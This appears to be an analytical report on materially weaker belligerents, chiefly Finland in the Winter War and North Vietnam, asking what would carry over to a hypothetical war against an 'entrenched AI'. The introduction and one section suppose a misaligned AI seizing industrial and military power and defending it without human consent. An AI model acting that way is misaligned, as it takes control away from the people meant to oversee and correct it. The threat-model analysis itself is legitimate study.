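# Materially weaker belligerents that won or survived against larger powers, and what would carry over to a contest with an entrenched AI

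## What it means to be materially weaker, and how often the weaker side wins

Political scientists call a war between sides of very unequal material strength an asymmetric conflict. The side with more people, weapons and factories wins most such wars, but the weaker side wins a sizeable minority. Finland fought the Soviet Union in the winter of 1939–40, gave up about a tenth of its territory and kept its independence. North Vietnam fought the United States until the last American combat troops left in 1973, and conquered South Vietnam two years later. Historians disagree about what made up for these countries' material weakness.

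People now ask the question about artificial intelligence too, because an AI system with goals that nobody intended might one day control more factories and weapons than the people who want to stop it. Resistance after that point would be hopeless if the materially stronger side always won, so any exceptions are worth studying in advance.

A *belligerent* is a state or organised armed movement that is a party to a war. It is *materially weaker* when it has far fewer of the resources that wars consume (people, weapons and economic output) than its enemy. This definition excludes quality, so a small, superbly trained army is still materially weaker. Its training is an *offsetting factor*, which is anything that lets a weaker side do better than expected from the ratio of resources.

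A belligerent *wins* if it achieves its war aims, and *survives* if its state or movement continues to exist, even with less territory. Finland survived in 1940 without winning, while North Vietnam did both. Statistics on war outcomes tend to combine the two, which causes problems later in this report.

### Three yardsticks of strength

Economic output is the measure of material strength closest to what a long war consumes, because a state can turn it into shells, wages and replacement tanks. *Who Wins Wars?* (Federle, Rohner and Schularick, 2025) estimates how much it helps. Comparing rich and poor states directly would mislead, because bad government can weaken both an economy and an army. The paper therefore looks at 742 interstate disputes from 1977 to 2013 and uses swings in world commodity prices, which can enrich an oil or coffee exporter however well or badly it is governed. A windfall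 worth 10% of GDP raised a country's chance of winning, instead of drawing, by 3.2 percentage points.

The effect looks small because only about a tenth of a windfall reached the military budget. If money affects outcomes only through military spending, they calculate, spending an extra 10% of GDP on the armed forces would add about 32 points. But their evidence comes mostly from threats, shows of force and limited clashes, and only 1.4% of the disputes, about ten, were full wars.

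A second measure is the size of the population and of the armed forces. It can favour the side with the weaker economy. In 1937 China had far more people than Japan, a large army and a sizeable total output. Japan's economy produced more per head, and by the end of 1938 it had taken Shanghai, Nanjing and Wuhan. An opinion column in CounterPunch (2019) cites this war in a summary of work by the political scientist Michael Beckley, who multiplies total output by output per head to reflect both efficiency and size.

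The ratio of forces facing each other at the front can differ a great deal from the ratio of totals. Suppose a defender spreads 100 units evenly over ten sectors and an attacker has 150, an overall lead of 1.5 to 1. If the attacker puts 30 units into each of the three sectors where it wants to break through and screens the other seven with the remaining 60, it leads by 3 to 1 in those three.

An old rule of thumb holds that a defender in prepared positions on good ground can hold off three times its own number. Davis's RAND study *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat* (1995) shows that if this is true in each sector, an attacker that concentrates its forces needs only about 1.5 to 1 across the whole theatre to break even. In mobile fighting, where the defender has no prepared positions, Davis puts the break-even ratio at about 0.8 or 0.9, so an attacker with fewer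 troops overall can still win. The advantage from concentrating lasts only until the defender moves its reserves, and Davis stresses that the speed of that movement matters as much as the numbers.

The best measure of material strength depends on how long the war lasts. The outcome of a campaign that ends within days depends on the troops and equipment already at the front, since economic output hardly has time to matter. Output matters more in a war that lasts years, because it replaces losses.

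### How often the weaker side wins

The best-known count of such wars measures strength by population and armed forces, partly because usable figures for national output go back only to the 1920s. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He then halved the stronger side's product, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He classed the war as asymmetric if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

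For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965 the sum runs as follows:

- United States: 194 million people × 2.5 million in the armed forces ÷ 2 ≈ 243 trillion
- North Vietnam: 19 million people × 256,000 in the armed forces ≈ 4.9 trillion

The ratio of American to North Vietnamese material power was about 50 to 1. Arreguín-Toft gives 49 to 1 for the two countries alone and 53 to 1 with the allies that sent combat troops. The figure combines population and troop numbers. The United States had about 10 times as many people and about 10 times as many soldiers as North Vietnam, and half the product of those two ratios is about 50.

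Soldiers come out of the population, so multiplying population by troop numbers comes close to counting one advantage twice. A state with ten times its enemy's people, and the same share of them in uniform, scores 100 before halving. A state with 3.2 times the people and 3.2 times the soldiers passes the 5-to-1 threshold even after halving, so some of the wars in the data were much less lopsided than "five to one" suggests.

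The index also measures what a state could have sent rather than what it did send. Arreguín-Toft concedes that the United States never devoted half its population and armed forces to Vietnam, but argues that a measure of relative power should capture potential. That is defensible, but it makes some victories by weaker sides look more surprising than they were. If a great power sends a tenth of its strength and loses, the index counts it as far stronger than its opponent, even though the forces in the field may have been much more evenly matched.

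In his later book, also titled *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft finds that the weaker side won 57 of 200 asymmetric wars (28.5%) between 1800 and 2003. Its share of wins rose from 11.8% in 1800–49 to 20.5% in 1850–99, 34.9% in 1900–49 and 51.2% in 1950–99. He attributes the rise to a growing mismatch between the two sides' strategies, but there are several rival explanations.

The 28.5% figure includes stalemates and unfinished wars as well as outright victories by the weaker side, because the 2001 article codes them all as losses for the stronger side. It therefore counts the Korean War as a loss for the stronger side, just as it does Vietnam. The article also codes the Winter War of 1939–40 and the Gulf War of 1991 as wins for the stronger side, although Finland kept its independence and Saddam Hussein's government lasted another twelve years. Weaker sides therefore won outright less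 than 28.5% of the time and very probably survived more often than that, but these data don't show how much more often.

The 51.2% figure for recent decades rests on 43 wars, in 22 of which the stronger side failed. If five of those 22 were really draws, the weaker side's share of wins would fall to about 40%. The upward trend would remain, but the data are not strong enough to show that the weak now win half the time.

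The count also has a selection problem, because it includes a weaker side only if it fights. It includes Finland, which refused Soviet demands in 1939, but not Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which accepted similar demands and let Soviet troops in without a war. If weak states tend to fight when they see some chance and give way when they see none, then the 28.5% figure overstates the prospects of a belligerent that has no choice about fighting. Arreguín-Toft also left out the few wars in which the ratio of forces moved sharply towards equality partway through. That would exclude a weaker side whose powerful ally joined the fighting and narrowed the gap.

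Material strength still matters. Stronger sides won 71.5% of these wars, and Arreguín-Toft himself concludes that relative power alone explains most outcomes since 1800.

### Why numbers count for so much: Lanchester's laws

The base rate shows how often weaker sides win, but not why. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed an explanation for individual battles in a series of articles in 1914, later published as the book *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). He reasoned that when lines of swordsmen fight, each man faces one opponent, and the larger side's extra men mostly wait behind. With guns, many men can fire at the same target, so each man in the smaller force comes under heavier fire than each man in the larger one.

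Let A and B be the numbers on each side, and let a and b be the effectiveness of one unit, meaning the rate at which it puts enemies out of action. When both sides aim their fire, losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

dA/dt = −bB  and  dB/dt = −aA

*Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) shows that aA² − bB² then stays constant throughout the fight, because its rate of change is −2abAB + 2abAB, which is zero. If it starts out positive, side A still has units left when B has none. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the *square* of its numbers, which is known as the square law.

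When both sides fire blindly into an area, as artillery often does, a larger force also offers more targets. Losses depend on both numbers at once:

dA/dt = −bAB  and  dB/dt = −aAB

In this case aA − bB stays constant, so a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, not by their square. This is the linear law, and it also roughly describes Lanchester's duelling swordsmen.

Take 300 units against 100 and let them fight to the end:

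| Effectiveness of each unit on the smaller side | Result under the linear law | Result under the square law |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the enemy's | Larger side wins with 200 left | Larger side wins with 283 left |
| 3 times the enemy's | Break-even | Larger side wins with 245 left |
| 9 times the enemy's | Smaller side wins with 67 left | Break-even |

A force outnumbered 3 to 1 needs three times the effectiveness per unit to break even under the linear law, and nine times under the square law. Lanchester gave the example of a machine-gunner with the firepower of sixteen riflemen. Under aimed fire he replaces only four of them, because the enemy can concentrate on him the fire it would have spread over four men, so he lasts a quarter as long as each of them would.

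Under the square law, a smaller army can improve its chances without better weapons by fighting a larger enemy's forces separately. An army of 50,000 has only about half the fighting strength of a combined force of 70,000 (25 against 49). But if the 70,000 come as separate armies of 40,000 and 30,000, the 50,000 can beat the first with 30,000 men left over, and then fight the second on even terms.

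The laws describe real battles poorly. The Dupuy Institute, which compiles data on past battles, checked 628 engagements and found little support for the square law or for the various 3-to-1 rules. The relation between force ratios and loss ratios looked much the same in 1600–1900 as in 1904–1991, although Lanchester's contrast between old and modern weapons implies that it should have changed. In *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), the square law predicted German strength at the Battle of Kursk in 1943 less accurately than a simple average would have. Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in *Air Power Review*, found no square law in several air campaigns either, although air combat might be expected to suit the law best because every aircraft is an individual target. They did find a consistent difference between attacking and defending. Part of the reason for the laws' poor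 record may be chance, to which *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the poor fit between such models and particular battles.

Davis calls the simple Lanchester equations a poor basis for describing most combat, because effectiveness changes from hour to hour with terrain and preparation, and because commanders manoeuvre, hold back reserves and break off battles they are losing. Lanchester admitted that he could not put morale or leadership into an equation. Two other omissions matter more for whole wars. The basic equations start from a fixed stock of units, with no factories or recruits to replace losses, and they run until one side has nothing left. Governments often stop long before that, because what they are fighting for no longer justifies the losses and expense. The equations are still useful as a warning that when every unit can shoot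 at every enemy unit, modestly better units do not make up for being heavily outnumbered.

### Four candidate factors

Each of the usual explanations for a weaker side's success changes something that the simple equations hold fixed.

Terrain covers the ground, water, climate and distance that make an attacker's units less effective or keep many of them from reaching the front. If prepared positions on good ground let a defender hold against three times its number, then under the square law they give it a ninefold advantage in each unit's kill rate.

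Outside supply means weapons, money, labour or intelligence from a third party whose base the stronger side does not attack. It lets the weaker side replace more of its losses than its population and output would suggest, and the stronger side cannot stop it at the source without widening the war.

A stronger side has limited aims when it does not seek to destroy its opponent, or when its goals are not worth its full effort. The fighting can then end while the weaker side still exists. The weaker side can influence these aims but cannot determine them.

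Operational skill is competence in planning and using forces, as distinct from their number or equipment. Lanchester's army of 50,000, for example, uses it to fight the enemy one part at a time.

### An entrenched AI, and two contests

An *entrenched AI* is a misaligned AI system that holds a large industrial and military base and can defend it without human consent. *Misaligned* means that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. An AI system that still needs people to run its power stations, repair its machines or fight its battles is not yet entrenched in this sense, because those people could refuse.

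No war against an entrenched AI has taken place, so there is no base rate. Some measures of material strength would also fail. Population times armed forces would rank eight billion people far above an enemy with no citizens, which is plainly wrong. Economic output and the forces present at the front remain usable measures when machines do the work and the fighting.

Two contests need separate treatment. In the first, people face the entrenched AI alone. They may have less output and fewer weapons than the AI and also be slower and less skilful, and these deficits multiply. Under the square law, a force outnumbered 3 to 1 whose units are half as effective has one eighteenth of its enemy's fighting strength. In the second, an *aligned AI*, one that reliably acts as the people it serves intend, arrives later and fights alongside human allies from a smaller base. It might match its opponent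 in speed and planning. The remaining gap would then be mostly material, so this contest is the closer parallel to a war between a small state and a large one.

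## Finland against the Soviet Union, 1939–40

The Soviet Union invaded Finland on 30 November 1939, three months into the Second World War. In October Stalin had asked Finland for land near Leningrad, several islands and a naval base, and the Finnish government had offered only a small part of what he wanted. The Winter War lasted 105 days. Finnish troops stopped the invasion in December and destroyed two Soviet divisions around the turn of the year. The Red Army broke through in February. In March Finland signed a peace treaty that gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded, but it kept its government, army and independence.

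### Forces and losses

| | Finland | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.8 million | about 170 million |
| Soldiers at the start | about 300,000 | 425,000–450,000 |
| Soldiers by March 1940 | 346,000 | 760,000, or up to a million by one count |
| Tanks | 10 fit for combat | 2,514 at the start, 6,541 at the end |
| Combat aircraft | 114 at the start | 2,500–3,880 |
| Dead and missing | 25,904 | 126,875–167,976 |
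| Wounded (Soviet figure includes the sick) | 43,557 | 188,671–207,538 |
| Tanks destroyed or disabled | 20–30 | 1,200–3,543 |
| Aircraft lost | 62 | 900–1,000, fewer than half of them in combat |

The Soviet Union had about 45 times as many people as Finland, but the armies in the field were much closer in size. By March Finland had 9% of its population in uniform, while the Soviet Union had sent roughly 0.5% of its own. The gap in equipment was far wider. Finland had almost no tanks and few anti-tank guns, and it began the war with enough cartridges, shells and fuel to last between 19 and 60 days.

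Soviet losses are uncertain because the government announced only 48,475 dead in 1940. Historians working in the archives later raised the figure to 126,875, and a database of names in the Russian State Military Archive now lists 167,976. Estimates of tank losses vary partly because sources define a loss differently. One report to the Soviet chief of staff counted 3,543 tank casualties but only 316 tanks destroyed, so Soviet workshops probably repaired most of the damaged tanks.

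Between five and six and a half Soviet soldiers died for every Finn, but Finland still lost seven to nine times as many people as the Soviet Union did relative to population. If both sides had kept fighting at that rate, Finland would have run out of soldiers first, so it could survive only if Moscow decided to stop.

### A division on a single road

The Finnish command expected the main attack on the Karelian Isthmus, the strip between the Gulf of Finland and Lake Ladoga that leads from Leningrad towards Helsinki. It assumed the forests north of the lake could support no more than five Soviet divisions, but the Soviet Union sent twelve. War on the Rocks describes an invasion by 21 divisions on eight main lines of advance, along a border about 800 miles long.

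Most of that border ran through forest and swamp with no roads. By the end of December the snow was about a metre deep, and anyone without skis had to keep to a road or hardly move at all. A Soviet division with its tanks, guns and lorries therefore became a thin column up to twenty miles long. Only the units at the front could fire at an enemy blocking the way, and the rest were exposed on both flanks. Tree cover and only about five hours of daylight kept Soviet aircraft from helping much. Supply was difficult even before the troops reached Finland. According to *The Soviet-Finnish War, 1939-1940*, a study from the US Military Academy, the border lay 50 to 150 miles from the railway between Leningrad and Murmansk, and the roads running west were few and poor.

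The fighting around Suomussalmi, a village 25 miles inside Finland, became the best-known example. The Soviet Ninth Army planned to pass through it to the Gulf of Bothnia and cut Finland in two. Its 163rd Rifle Division took the village on 7 December, but a Finnish brigade of fewer than 5,000 men kept it from going further. The 44th Motorised Rifle Division then set out from the border along the Raate road to join the 163rd.

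On 11 December the Finnish commander, Colonel Hjalmar Siilasvuo, put two infantry companies with some mortars and guns on a ridge between two lakes, about six miles short of the village. They stopped the whole 44th Division, which had about fifty tanks and far more artillery than the Finns but could use only a fraction of them from a narrow dirt road. The division's infantry had several hundred pairs of skis but no training in using them, so they stayed within a few hundred yards of the road.

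Finnish ski patrols watched the column constantly and raided it day and night. The Soviet commander, Vinogradov, had no patrols that could follow them into the forest, and he concluded that he faced a much larger force. His attacks on the roadblock on 24 and 25 December were weak, and he cancelled another planned for the 28th after two Finnish companies raided his troops that morning. Meanwhile, Siilasvuo, who by then had 11,500 men, attacked the 163rd Division on 27 December and broke it in two days, only six to eight miles beyond the roadblock that was holding up the 44th.

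To destroy the 44th as well, Siilasvuo had to get his own troops and supplies through the forest. Earlier fighting had shown that a flanking attack in such country failed beyond about three miles, because supplies, messages and artillery could not keep up. His men drove a snowplough over a chain of frozen lakes four to six miles south of the Raate road. Where the plough could not go, a skier led a horse through the snow, and more horses followed with heavier and heavier sledges until they had packed down a track. The Finns could now attack the column fifteen miles behind its front.

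The first of these attacks came on the night of 1 January. A battalion of about a thousand men travelled along the winter road, ate a hot meal, and skied the last three miles in the dark, pulling machine guns on sledges. Shortly after midnight two companies overran the sentries and reached the road. They had missed their target by about 500 yards and by luck hit an artillery battalion whose guns all pointed west, towards the roadblock. Within two hours they held a stretch of the road, and engineers felled trees across it and mined them. At about seven in the morning supply troops brought up two anti-tank guns by sledge. When the Soviets counterattacked, these guns destroyed seven tanks in fifteen minutes.

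Cold and hunger then weakened the Soviet troops. The Finns pitched heated tents behind the ridge and relieved men in the line every two hours. Their patrols targeted the Soviet field kitchens and eventually destroyed or captured all 55. Many Soviet soldiers slept in holes in the snow, and they could not safely light fires at night once the Finns began attacking in strength.

Siilasvuo ordered a general attack for 5 January, with only eight field guns to support it. None of his task forces fully succeeded that day. On the 6th they cut the road in several more places, and late that evening Vinogradov authorised a retreat that many of his men had already begun. Organised resistance ended by the morning of the 8th. The Finns captured 43 tanks, 70 field guns and 6,000 rifles. A Finnish estimate put Soviet losses at 22,500 across both divisions and a regiment sent to help them, and Finnish losses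 at about 2,700. Later research on the Raate road alone puts casualties there at 7,000 to 9,000 Soviets and 400 Finns.

The Finns called a trapped force like this a *motti*, their word for a stack of firewood ready for chopping. The method had limits. North of Lake Ladoga, surrounded Soviet troops dug in their tanks, built log shelters and waited for supplies by air. Some held out for weeks or months, and the Finns, who lacked heavy artillery, had to use scarce troops to contain them.

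### How much was terrain, how much skill, and how much Soviet error

All of these causes were present at Suomussalmi, so that battle alone cannot show how much each contributed. Other fighting in similar terrain gives some idea.

British, American and White Russian troops with little skill in winter warfare fought the Red Army in northern Russia in 1919. Near Bolshie Ozerki, fewer than 2,000 of them, sheltering in log blockhouses, beat off two days of attacks by an estimated 7,000 men who had to wade through deep snow. Winter and shelter were therefore enough for defenders to hold off more than three times their number, which largely explains how the Finnish roadblocks held.

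The Finns destroyed the 44th Division by attacking through the snow, so the difficulty of winter attacks doesn't explain their victory. Almost everyone who tried such attacks in the 1919 campaign had fared badly. The Finns succeeded through skill and preparation: they had winter roads, heated tents and an army that could ski. But their skill depended on the forest. On the more open ground of the Karelian Isthmus, they tried to encircle three Soviet divisions on 23 December and failed, losing 1,300 men.

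Soviet weakness also had several causes. Stalin's purges had removed three of the Red Army's five marshals and, by one count, 220 of its 264 commanders at division level or above. Political commissars had to approve the decisions of those who remained. The purges and the commissars surely contributed to failures like Vinogradov's, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the same officer corps broke the Finnish line in February after failing in December. The German army had no comparable purge, and it too struggled in these forests after 1941. Tuunainen's *New approaches to the study of Arctic warfare* quotes a German general who concluded that troops there adjusted only after "paying dearly for their experiences".

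The most damaging Soviet mistake was probably the plan. Boris Shaposhnikov, the chief of staff, wanted a long build-up and a concentrated attack on the Karelian Isthmus. Stalin wanted a quicker campaign and attacked along the whole border. According to War on the Rocks, he said the war would take no longer than two weeks. Keyes (1985), in *Stalin's Finland Fiasco*, cites prisoners whose political officers had promised them they would be in Helsinki by 21 December, Stalin's sixtieth birthday.

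Stalin's intelligence services had encouraged him. The Finnish historian Kimmo Rentola, who worked in the archives of the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, described what he found there in a lecture covered by the newspaper Kansan Uutiset. Stalin had read intercepted British reports that Finnish leaders thought their country unable to fight, and that Marshal Mannerheim, soon to be the Finnish commander-in-chief, privately favoured giving way over bases. The NKVD's man in Helsinki also reported that the army was weak and its soldiers discontented. Rentola considers this picture superficial but not entirely wrong, since the Finns did not believe in their chances if they fought alone either. It left out how they would react to an invasion that threatened the whole country.

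### The breakthrough in February

The Soviets could correct their bad plan more easily than they could overcome the forest. In late December Shaposhnikov stopped the frontal assaults, and on 7 January Semyon Timoshenko took command on condition that he could carry out the concentrated attack on the Isthmus.

The Finnish defences there, the Mannerheim Line, consisted mostly of trenches and log-covered dugouts, with some concrete bunkers. They had held in December largely because Soviet tanks and infantry fought separately. At Summa, on the western side, tanks drove through the line on 19 December, but the infantry did not follow. The Finns stayed in their trenches and later destroyed twenty of the stranded tanks.

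Timoshenko spent January fixing this. He raised the force on the Isthmus from ten divisions to about 25, and one of his armies put three quarters of its strength against a 16-kilometre stretch of the line. Scouts located the Finnish fortifications, and one division rehearsed its assault on life-size models of them. Infantry now advanced with the tanks, which made it much harder for Finns with petrol bombs to get close. The cold had done great harm to Soviet troops in the forest, but it helped them on the Isthmus because tanks could cross frozen swamps and lakes.

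On 1 February Soviet guns fired 300,000 shells in 24 hours. Finnish gunners were so short of ammunition that they had orders to fire only at direct attacks. By 11 February the Soviets had about 460,000 men, 3,350 guns and 3,000 tanks on the Isthmus against about 150,000 Finns. They outnumbered the Finns by about three to one, up from less than two to one in December. That day they broke through at Summa. Soviet infantry still attacked in dense formations and died in large numbers, but these losses no longer stopped the advance.

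Mannerheim ordered a retreat to a second line on 15 February. By 5 March Soviet troops were in the suburbs of Viipuri, one of Finland's largest cities, and had crossed the frozen bay to its west. By 9 March the army on the Isthmus had almost no artillery ammunition. Finns still disagree about how long it could have kept fighting. Estimates range from a few days to a few weeks, or a couple of months at the most optimistic. Mannerheim urged the government to make peace while the army still gave Finland bargaining power.

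### Help that came late, and an expedition that never sailed

Other countries gave Finland much sympathy but only modest quantities of weapons. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union. Britain, France, Italy, Sweden and the United States supplied aircraft, and the Finnish air force grew by more than half despite its losses. About 12,000 foreign volunteers came, most of them Swedes, but the main contingent reached the front only in the last days of the war. Germany, which had signed a pact with Stalin in August 1939, blocked most arms shipments. Foreign supplies did not come close to replacing the shells Finland fired on the Isthmus, where it lost the battle.

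Britain and France planned to land about 135,000 troops in Norway, with the first convoys sailing on 12 March and landings starting on the 20th. Helping Finland was partly a pretext for seizing the iron mines of northern Sweden, which lay along the route and supplied up to 40% of Germany's iron. Norway and Sweden refused to let the troops through. *The Soviet-Finnish War, 1939-1940* names the Arctic port of Petsamo as the only entry point that avoided neutral territory, and Soviet troops had taken it in December. The Finnish government had good reason to doubt that the expedition would arrive in time, or at all.

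Stalin seems to have taken the threat of foreign intervention more seriously. By late December he had already warned a general that a long war would bring it about. The French were also discussing air attacks on the Soviet oil fields in the Caucasus. Rentola told Moore, in *Finland's Winter War of 1939 with Kimmo Rentola* (2023), that the plan to bomb Baku and other oil cities forced Stalin to make peace. He also connects the fear of intervention with the decision of 5 March 1940 to shoot some 25,000 Polish prisoners, mainly officers, who might otherwise have joined a Western force.

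The threat of an Allied expedition probably did not force Stalin to make peace. On 6 March the Soviets turned down a Finnish request for an armistice and then added to their demands, which suggests they were not desperate to end the war. But Soviet intelligence overestimated the coming expedition in February and March, and that gave Stalin a reason not to march on Helsinki that spring. The threat of the expedition, which never sailed, may have helped Finland more than all the aid that arrived.

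### What Stalin wanted

Historians disagree about whether Stalin meant to conquer Finland. If he only wanted a safer border, Finland's survival owes less to its army than it seems to.

The main evidence that Stalin meant to conquer Finland is the government he set up. On 1 December, the second day of the war, Moscow announced a "People's Government" of Finland at Terijoki, a village just across the border. Its leader was Otto Kuusinen, a Finnish communist who had lived in the Soviet Union for two decades. The next day he signed a treaty with Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, that granted everything Stalin had asked for in October and was to be ratified in Helsinki.

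Keyes shows that the preparations began before the war. On 13 November, the day the border talks ended, Kuusinen wrote to summon Arvo Tuominen, the head of the banned Finnish Communist Party, to Moscow. On 21 November a courier brought Tuominen an order to serve as prime minister. He refused and told the party underground in Finland to refuse too. Keyes concludes that Stalin wanted a buffer for Leningrad and a satellite government, with annexation as a possible later step.

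The October talks suggest instead that Stalin would have settled for limited gains. He asked for a border further from Leningrad, some islands and a 30-year lease on the Hanko peninsula, and offered twice as much land in Soviet Karelia in return. He reduced some of his demands when the Finns objected. He also presided at six of the seven meetings, which jkpaasikivi.fi's *Paasikivi in Moscow* reports that Stalin's biographer Stephen Kotkin considers unprecedented. Kotkin takes it as a sign that Stalin wanted a deal. The Russian historian Alexander Chubaryan says that no document in the Russian archives supports a plan to annex Finland.

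The two sets of evidence are easier to reconcile if Stalin's aims changed with the losses he expected. In October he was willing to bargain. When the talks failed, his intelligence services were telling him that Finland could hardly resist, and taking the whole country looked easy. The absence of an annexation plan is weak evidence of limited aims, because a government under Kuusinen would have ended Finnish independence without one. For two months Moscow refused to deal with any other Finnish government, which is hard to explain if the war was only over a border.

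### Why he settled

From 10 January the Finnish writer Hella Wuolijoki met the Soviet ambassador to Sweden, Alexandra Kollontai, in Stockholm. On 29 January, according to talvisota.fi's *Peace negotiations*, Finland learned through Stockholm that Moscow was prepared to negotiate. Stalin had dropped Kuusinen before the Soviet breakthrough, when the Red Army had little to show for two months of fighting. There is therefore a good case that Finnish resistance in December and January saved the country's independence.

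Stalin did not revive Kuusinen's government after the February offensive, but he did demand harsher terms. By then he had reasons to end the war quickly. His army had suffered heavy casualties, the war was embarrassing him abroad, and the spring thaw would soon make the forests and lakes hard to cross again. Britain and France were also supposedly planning a landing. If he kept fighting, all he could still gain was a hostile country that he would have to occupy.

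Stalin could also abandon his original plan, Rentola told Moore, because he had no rivals in Moscow to fear. A leader whose position at home depended on victory might have gone on to Helsinki, and the Finnish army could not have held him off for long. The army had delayed the Soviet advance and made conquest harder, and Stalin then chose not to continue.

### The settlements of 1940 and 1944

The Finnish delegation left for Moscow on 6 March. *Peace negotiations on focus* (Lähteenmäki, 2014) describes the journey as dangerous because the fighting was still going on. The two sides signed a peace treaty on 12 March, and the fighting ended the next day. Finland gave up the Karelian Isthmus with Viipuri, most of the land around Lake Ladoga, several islands and some territory in the north. It leased Hanko to the Soviet Union for 30 years and got Petsamo back. The ceded land made up 9% of the country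 and held 13% of its economic assets. More than 400,000 people, about 12% of the population, lost their homes.

Stalin had asked for much less in October and had offered land in exchange, so accepting looks better on paper, but the Finns had good reason to fear that it would lead to annexation. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and Stalin annexed all three in the summer of 1940. Finland might not have met the same fate, because he had asked it for something different.

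Finland was still in danger after the peace. According to Rentola, the Soviets planned another attack later in 1940 but dropped the plan after Hitler made clear that he did not want a new war in the Baltic. Finland then joined the German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 to recover its lost land, and by 1943 it was on the losing side. Rentola argues that Finland had to time its exit from that war carefully, waiting until Germany was too weak to punish it but leaving before the Red Army was free to overrun it.

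In June 1944 the Soviets launched a general offensive. The Finns, this time with German weapons and air support, stopped it that summer. The Allies had just landed in Normandy and Stalin was hurrying towards Berlin, so he had no more troops to send north. The armistice in September restored the 1940 border, gave Petsamo to the Soviets, replaced their base at Hanko with one close to Helsinki, and imposed reparations on Finland. Finland also had to drive out the German troops still in its north, but it escaped occupation.

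In Rentola's account, the Red Army tried and failed to take all of Finland in 1944. This casts doubt on some historians' view that Stalin could have taken it then, and that his failure to do so proves he never wanted it. *Noty o książkach*, a Polish notice of Rentola's book, reports his broader conclusion that Stalin was a pragmatist who learned to stop early once the losses outweighed the expected gains. In both 1940 and 1944, the Finnish army held out long enough to give Stalin reason to stop, and it helped that he had a larger war to think about.

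## North Vietnam against the United States, 1965–75

The Geneva conference of 1954 left Vietnam with a communist government in Hanoi, in the north, and an anti-communist one in Saigon, in the south. In 1959 Hanoi resumed an armed struggle to unite the country, at first mostly through southern guerrillas whom the Americans called the Viet Cong. By early 1965 Saigon was close to defeat. President Lyndon Johnson began bombing the North and sent combat troops to the South, where American troop numbers peaked at 543,000 in April 1969. The United States left after a peace agreement in January 1973, and North Vietnamese tanks drove into Saigon on 30 April 1975.

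The United States was about 50 times as strong as North Vietnam on the index of population and troops. North Vietnam also had very little industry, and the war lasted ten years, long enough for economic output to matter.

### Aid from the Soviet Union and China

The Soviet Union and China supplied most of what North Vietnam could not make. The CIA's *Estimates of Communist Aid to North Vietnam* (1974) gives the following values, in millions of dollars:

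| Year | Soviet military | Chinese military | Soviet economic | Chinese economic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 310 | 55 | 95 | 35 |
| 1966 | 500 | 110 | 160 | 70 |
| 1967 | 675 | 155 | 235 | 120 |
| 1968 | 415 | 115 | 305 | 120 |
| 1969 | 175 | 140 | 385 | 90 |
| 1970 | 90 | 100 | 345 | 60 |
| 1971 | 160 | 110 | 315 | 100 |
| 1972 | 355 | 215 | 200 | 85 |
| Total | 2,680 | 1,000 | 2,040 | 680 |

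The total is $6.4 billion, but the dollar values are rough. The agency's estimate of military aid from all donors in 1967 is $830 million here, but it was $660 million in the earlier *International Communist Aid to North Vietnam* (1968). Chinese sources give much higher figures. Shao and Zhang, in *Reassessment of Beijing's economic and military aid to Hanoi's War, 1964–75*, put Chinese aid from the 1950s to 1975 at more than $20 billion, including the cost of keeping Chinese troops in North Vietnam.

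In 1965 China sent North Vietnam about 221,000 firearms, 4,400 artillery pieces and 1.8 million shells, roughly three to five times as many of each as the year before. The Soviet Union concentrated on air defence. Gateway to Russia's *How USSR helped North Vietnam* reports that over the whole war the Soviet Union delivered 95 anti-aircraft missile systems, more than 5,000 anti-aircraft guns and 2,000 tanks, and sent about 10,000 specialists. Việt Nam News' *Soviet military experts* reports that 2,266 of them had come by May 1966 to help train ten missile regiments.

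China also sent about 320,000 soldiers to North Vietnam between 1965 and 1969, with 170,000 there at the peak. They manned anti-aircraft guns, repaired railways and built roads, which freed North Vietnamese soldiers and workers for the war in the South. In 1967 China agreed to supply 450,000 tonnes of food, about 24 kilograms for each person in the North.

The United States could not attack the factories behind this aid without going to war with one of two nuclear powers. It was reluctant even to attack the goods on arrival, because the White House feared widening the war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2005) describes American pilots watching 40-car trains near Hanoi and ships unloading in Haiphong, the main port, but seldom having permission to bomb them. In 1968 an informant told the CIA that Soviet merchant ships, with armed escorts, would shoot their way into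 Haiphong if the Americans mined it. The agency's analysts doubted this, and when President Richard Nixon mined the port in 1972, the Soviet Union did not fight.

The two donors, the Soviet Union and China, were also rivals who each claimed to lead the communist world. Radchenko, in *The Vietnam War and the Sino-Soviet Split*, argues that each treated the war as a chance to prove itself as an ally and discredit the other. Both found it hard to refuse Hanoi, and they gained little control over it. In 1967 the Soviet Union and its European allies encouraged Hanoi to put more weight on political aims, and Hanoi rejected the advice. In 1968 China objected when Hanoi opened talks with the Americans. China then cut its deliveries of shells from 2.1 million that year to 400,000 in 1970 and brought its troops home, but the talks went on. When Mao Zedong began his own reconciliation with Washington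 in 1971, he raised aid again to reassure the North Vietnamese.

### The Ho Chi Minh Trail

Supplies still had to reach the South, and many went by the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads, paths and waterways through eastern Laos. Nalty's *The War Against Trucks* describes how transport on the trail grew from porters and bicycles to a fleet of lorries.

The forces Hanoi supplied in South Vietnam needed little. A wiki article on Fandom says they required about 120 tons a day, a fifth of what a single heavy American division used. The source is weak, but a low figure is plausible, because guerrillas and light infantry with few vehicles would need far less than an American division, and they obtained much of their food inside South Vietnam. By mid-1965, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the North could move 400 tons of supplies and 5,000 men south each month. Half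 a dozen lorries a day could carry that tonnage, which works out at about 13 tons a day. Even if bombing had stopped nine lorries in ten, which would have been a remarkable achievement, Hanoi could have compensated by sending more.

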